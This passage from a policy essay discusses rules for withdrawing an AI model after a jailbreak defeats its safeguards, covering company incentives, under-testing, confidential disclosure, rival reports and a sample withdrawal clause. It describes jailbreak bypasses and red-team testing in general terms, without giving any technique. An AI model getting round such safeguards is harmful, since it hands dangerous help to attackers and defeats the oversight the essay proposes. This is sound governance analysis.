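The rule also treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. Most societies would rather lose $100 million than accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion and kills millions of people. Those deaths would be permanent, while an outage usually ends when the fix is ready. One remedy is to withdraw the model whenever the probability of an irreversible disaster exceeds a set limit, however damaging the outage would be. An outage can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a hospital loses a service it relies on, so this limit works best with a tested backup.

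A company that counts only its own losses when applying the rule will withdraw models too rarely. Suppose it bears $20 million of the $50 million daily cost of an outage and has assets of $50 billion. It could pay for at most 5% of a $1 trillion disaster, so at a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 its expected loss is no more than $5 million a day. It saves money by keeping the model online, even though society as a whole would be better off if the model were withdrawn. Making companies pay for the damage therefore can't solve the problem alone. In the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition to liability, and agrees that liability is vital but that the incentives "do not line up".

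### Incentives after launch

A company that withdraws a model loses income and often has to admit that the release was a mistake. The executives who would have to admit this may have approved the release themselves. Fear of a scandal or a government order gives the company some reason to act, but the loss from withdrawal is immediate and certain, while a disaster may never happen. One answer is to give the decision to people who did not approve the launch, and to make withdrawal the default once a bypass meets the trigger, so that the executives have to argue for keeping the model online.

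An automatic trigger creates a different problem, because a company can avoid having to withdraw a model by not looking for serious jailbreaks. A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a blog post about the June order, warned that the order gave AI companies a reason to under-test, since "you won't find what you don't look for". Regulators can respond by requiring outside tests and punishing companies that skip them, as Anthropic's own framework proposes. They can also give a company more time to repair a flaw it finds and reports itself, so that it has less reason to avoid testing.

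Researchers may keep quiet for similar reasons. In July 2026 a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have found a universal technique but said he was withholding it, partly to avoid causing more model bans. Nobody can judge the claim while he keeps the technique secret, but if it is true, the developer has lost a chance to fix a serious flaw before someone else finds it. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) argues that companies may also cooperate less if the government responds to their openness with recalls.

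Maldonado proposes treating jailbreaks more like software flaws. The government would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence, give it a fixed period to repair the safeguards, and escalate only if the repair failed. The law would also protect researchers who report flaws in good faith. A report would lead to withdrawal only if the developer couldn't fix or contain the problem, which should reassure most researchers, though not anyone who opposes withdrawal even then.

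Competitors have the opposite incentive. *Alexa, Cancel the Future*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that incentives "warp" once a company can use a safety report to shut down a rival's launch. Amazon is a poor example of a company sabotaging a rival because it had so much invested in Anthropic. The motives of the other companies that called officials before the June order are unknown.

A regulator should consider reports from rival companies, because rivals have the skill and motive to find real flaws. It should have an independent tester reproduce the bypass before it acts, and should require the reporter to disclose its commercial interests. The tester should also try the technique on other leading models, including the reporter's own, to discourage companies from reporting trivial flaws that their own models share.

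### The parts of a withdrawal clause

A company could put a withdrawal clause in its safety framework, or a legislature could write one into law. The wording and numbers below are illustrative.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An independent tester confirms a bypass that unlocks detailed help across a dangerous subject, beyond a baseline fixed at release |
| Deadline | The developer has 24 hours to fix or contain a bypass that is public or in use, and five days if someone reported it privately |
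| Decision-maker | The model comes down by default unless a board committee, without the executives who approved the release, votes to keep it up |
| Fallback model | An older model, named at launch and tested against the same bypass |
| Test for return | Outside testers who know how the fix works fail to restore the dangerous help within an agreed number of hours |
| Publication | Within a week, the developer publishes the dates, the severity and its reasons, but not the technique |

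The hardest part of the trigger is deciding whether to withdraw a model when rival models have the same capability. Maldonado wants the government to show, before it restricts a model, that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This requirement prevents pointless withdrawals, but meeting it could take weeks, and a developer could benefit from its competitors' carelessness. A compromise is to let the developer claim an exception if it can show publicly that attackers would do just as well with other models, since the developer usually has the evidence and should have to produce it.

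Under this approach, an independent tester would have responded to the June bypass by trying Amazon's technique on harder targets than those in Amazon's report. If the technique had unlocked no abilities beyond those of older models, Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic patched the bypass. If it had unlocked the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to contain the bypass in time or withdraw Fable 5.

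The deadline has to be long enough for a real repair, which 90 minutes was not, but short enough that the developer can't keep trying partial fixes for months. Allowing more time for private reports rewards researchers for not publishing the bypass. A developer that contains the bypass in time, for example by sending all questions on a subject to a weaker model, can take as long as it needs to make a permanent fix.

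If the committee votes to keep the model online, it should send its reasons to the regulator, including its estimates of *p*, *m* and *C*. The regulator could then ask a court to overrule the committee and, if the danger is imminent, to issue a temporary order. This leaves the first decision with the people who know the system best, but keeps it open to outside review.

The fallback model should be weak enough in the dangerous subject that jailbreaking it would not also meet the trigger for withdrawal. Naming the fallback at launch lets customers test their products with it before they need it.

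Since no test can rule out future jailbreaks, the test for returning a withdrawn model to service should require only that its safeguards are as strong as the developer claimed at release. If the case for release assumed that an expert needs about 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, several teams should each try for at least that long without finding one. One failed attempt would be weak evidence, since experts vary in skill and some are unlucky.

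The developer should publish its decisions to keep a model online as well as its decisions to withdraw one. If it published only withdrawals, outsiders could not tell whether a year without any had no serious bypasses or whether the committee had excused them all.
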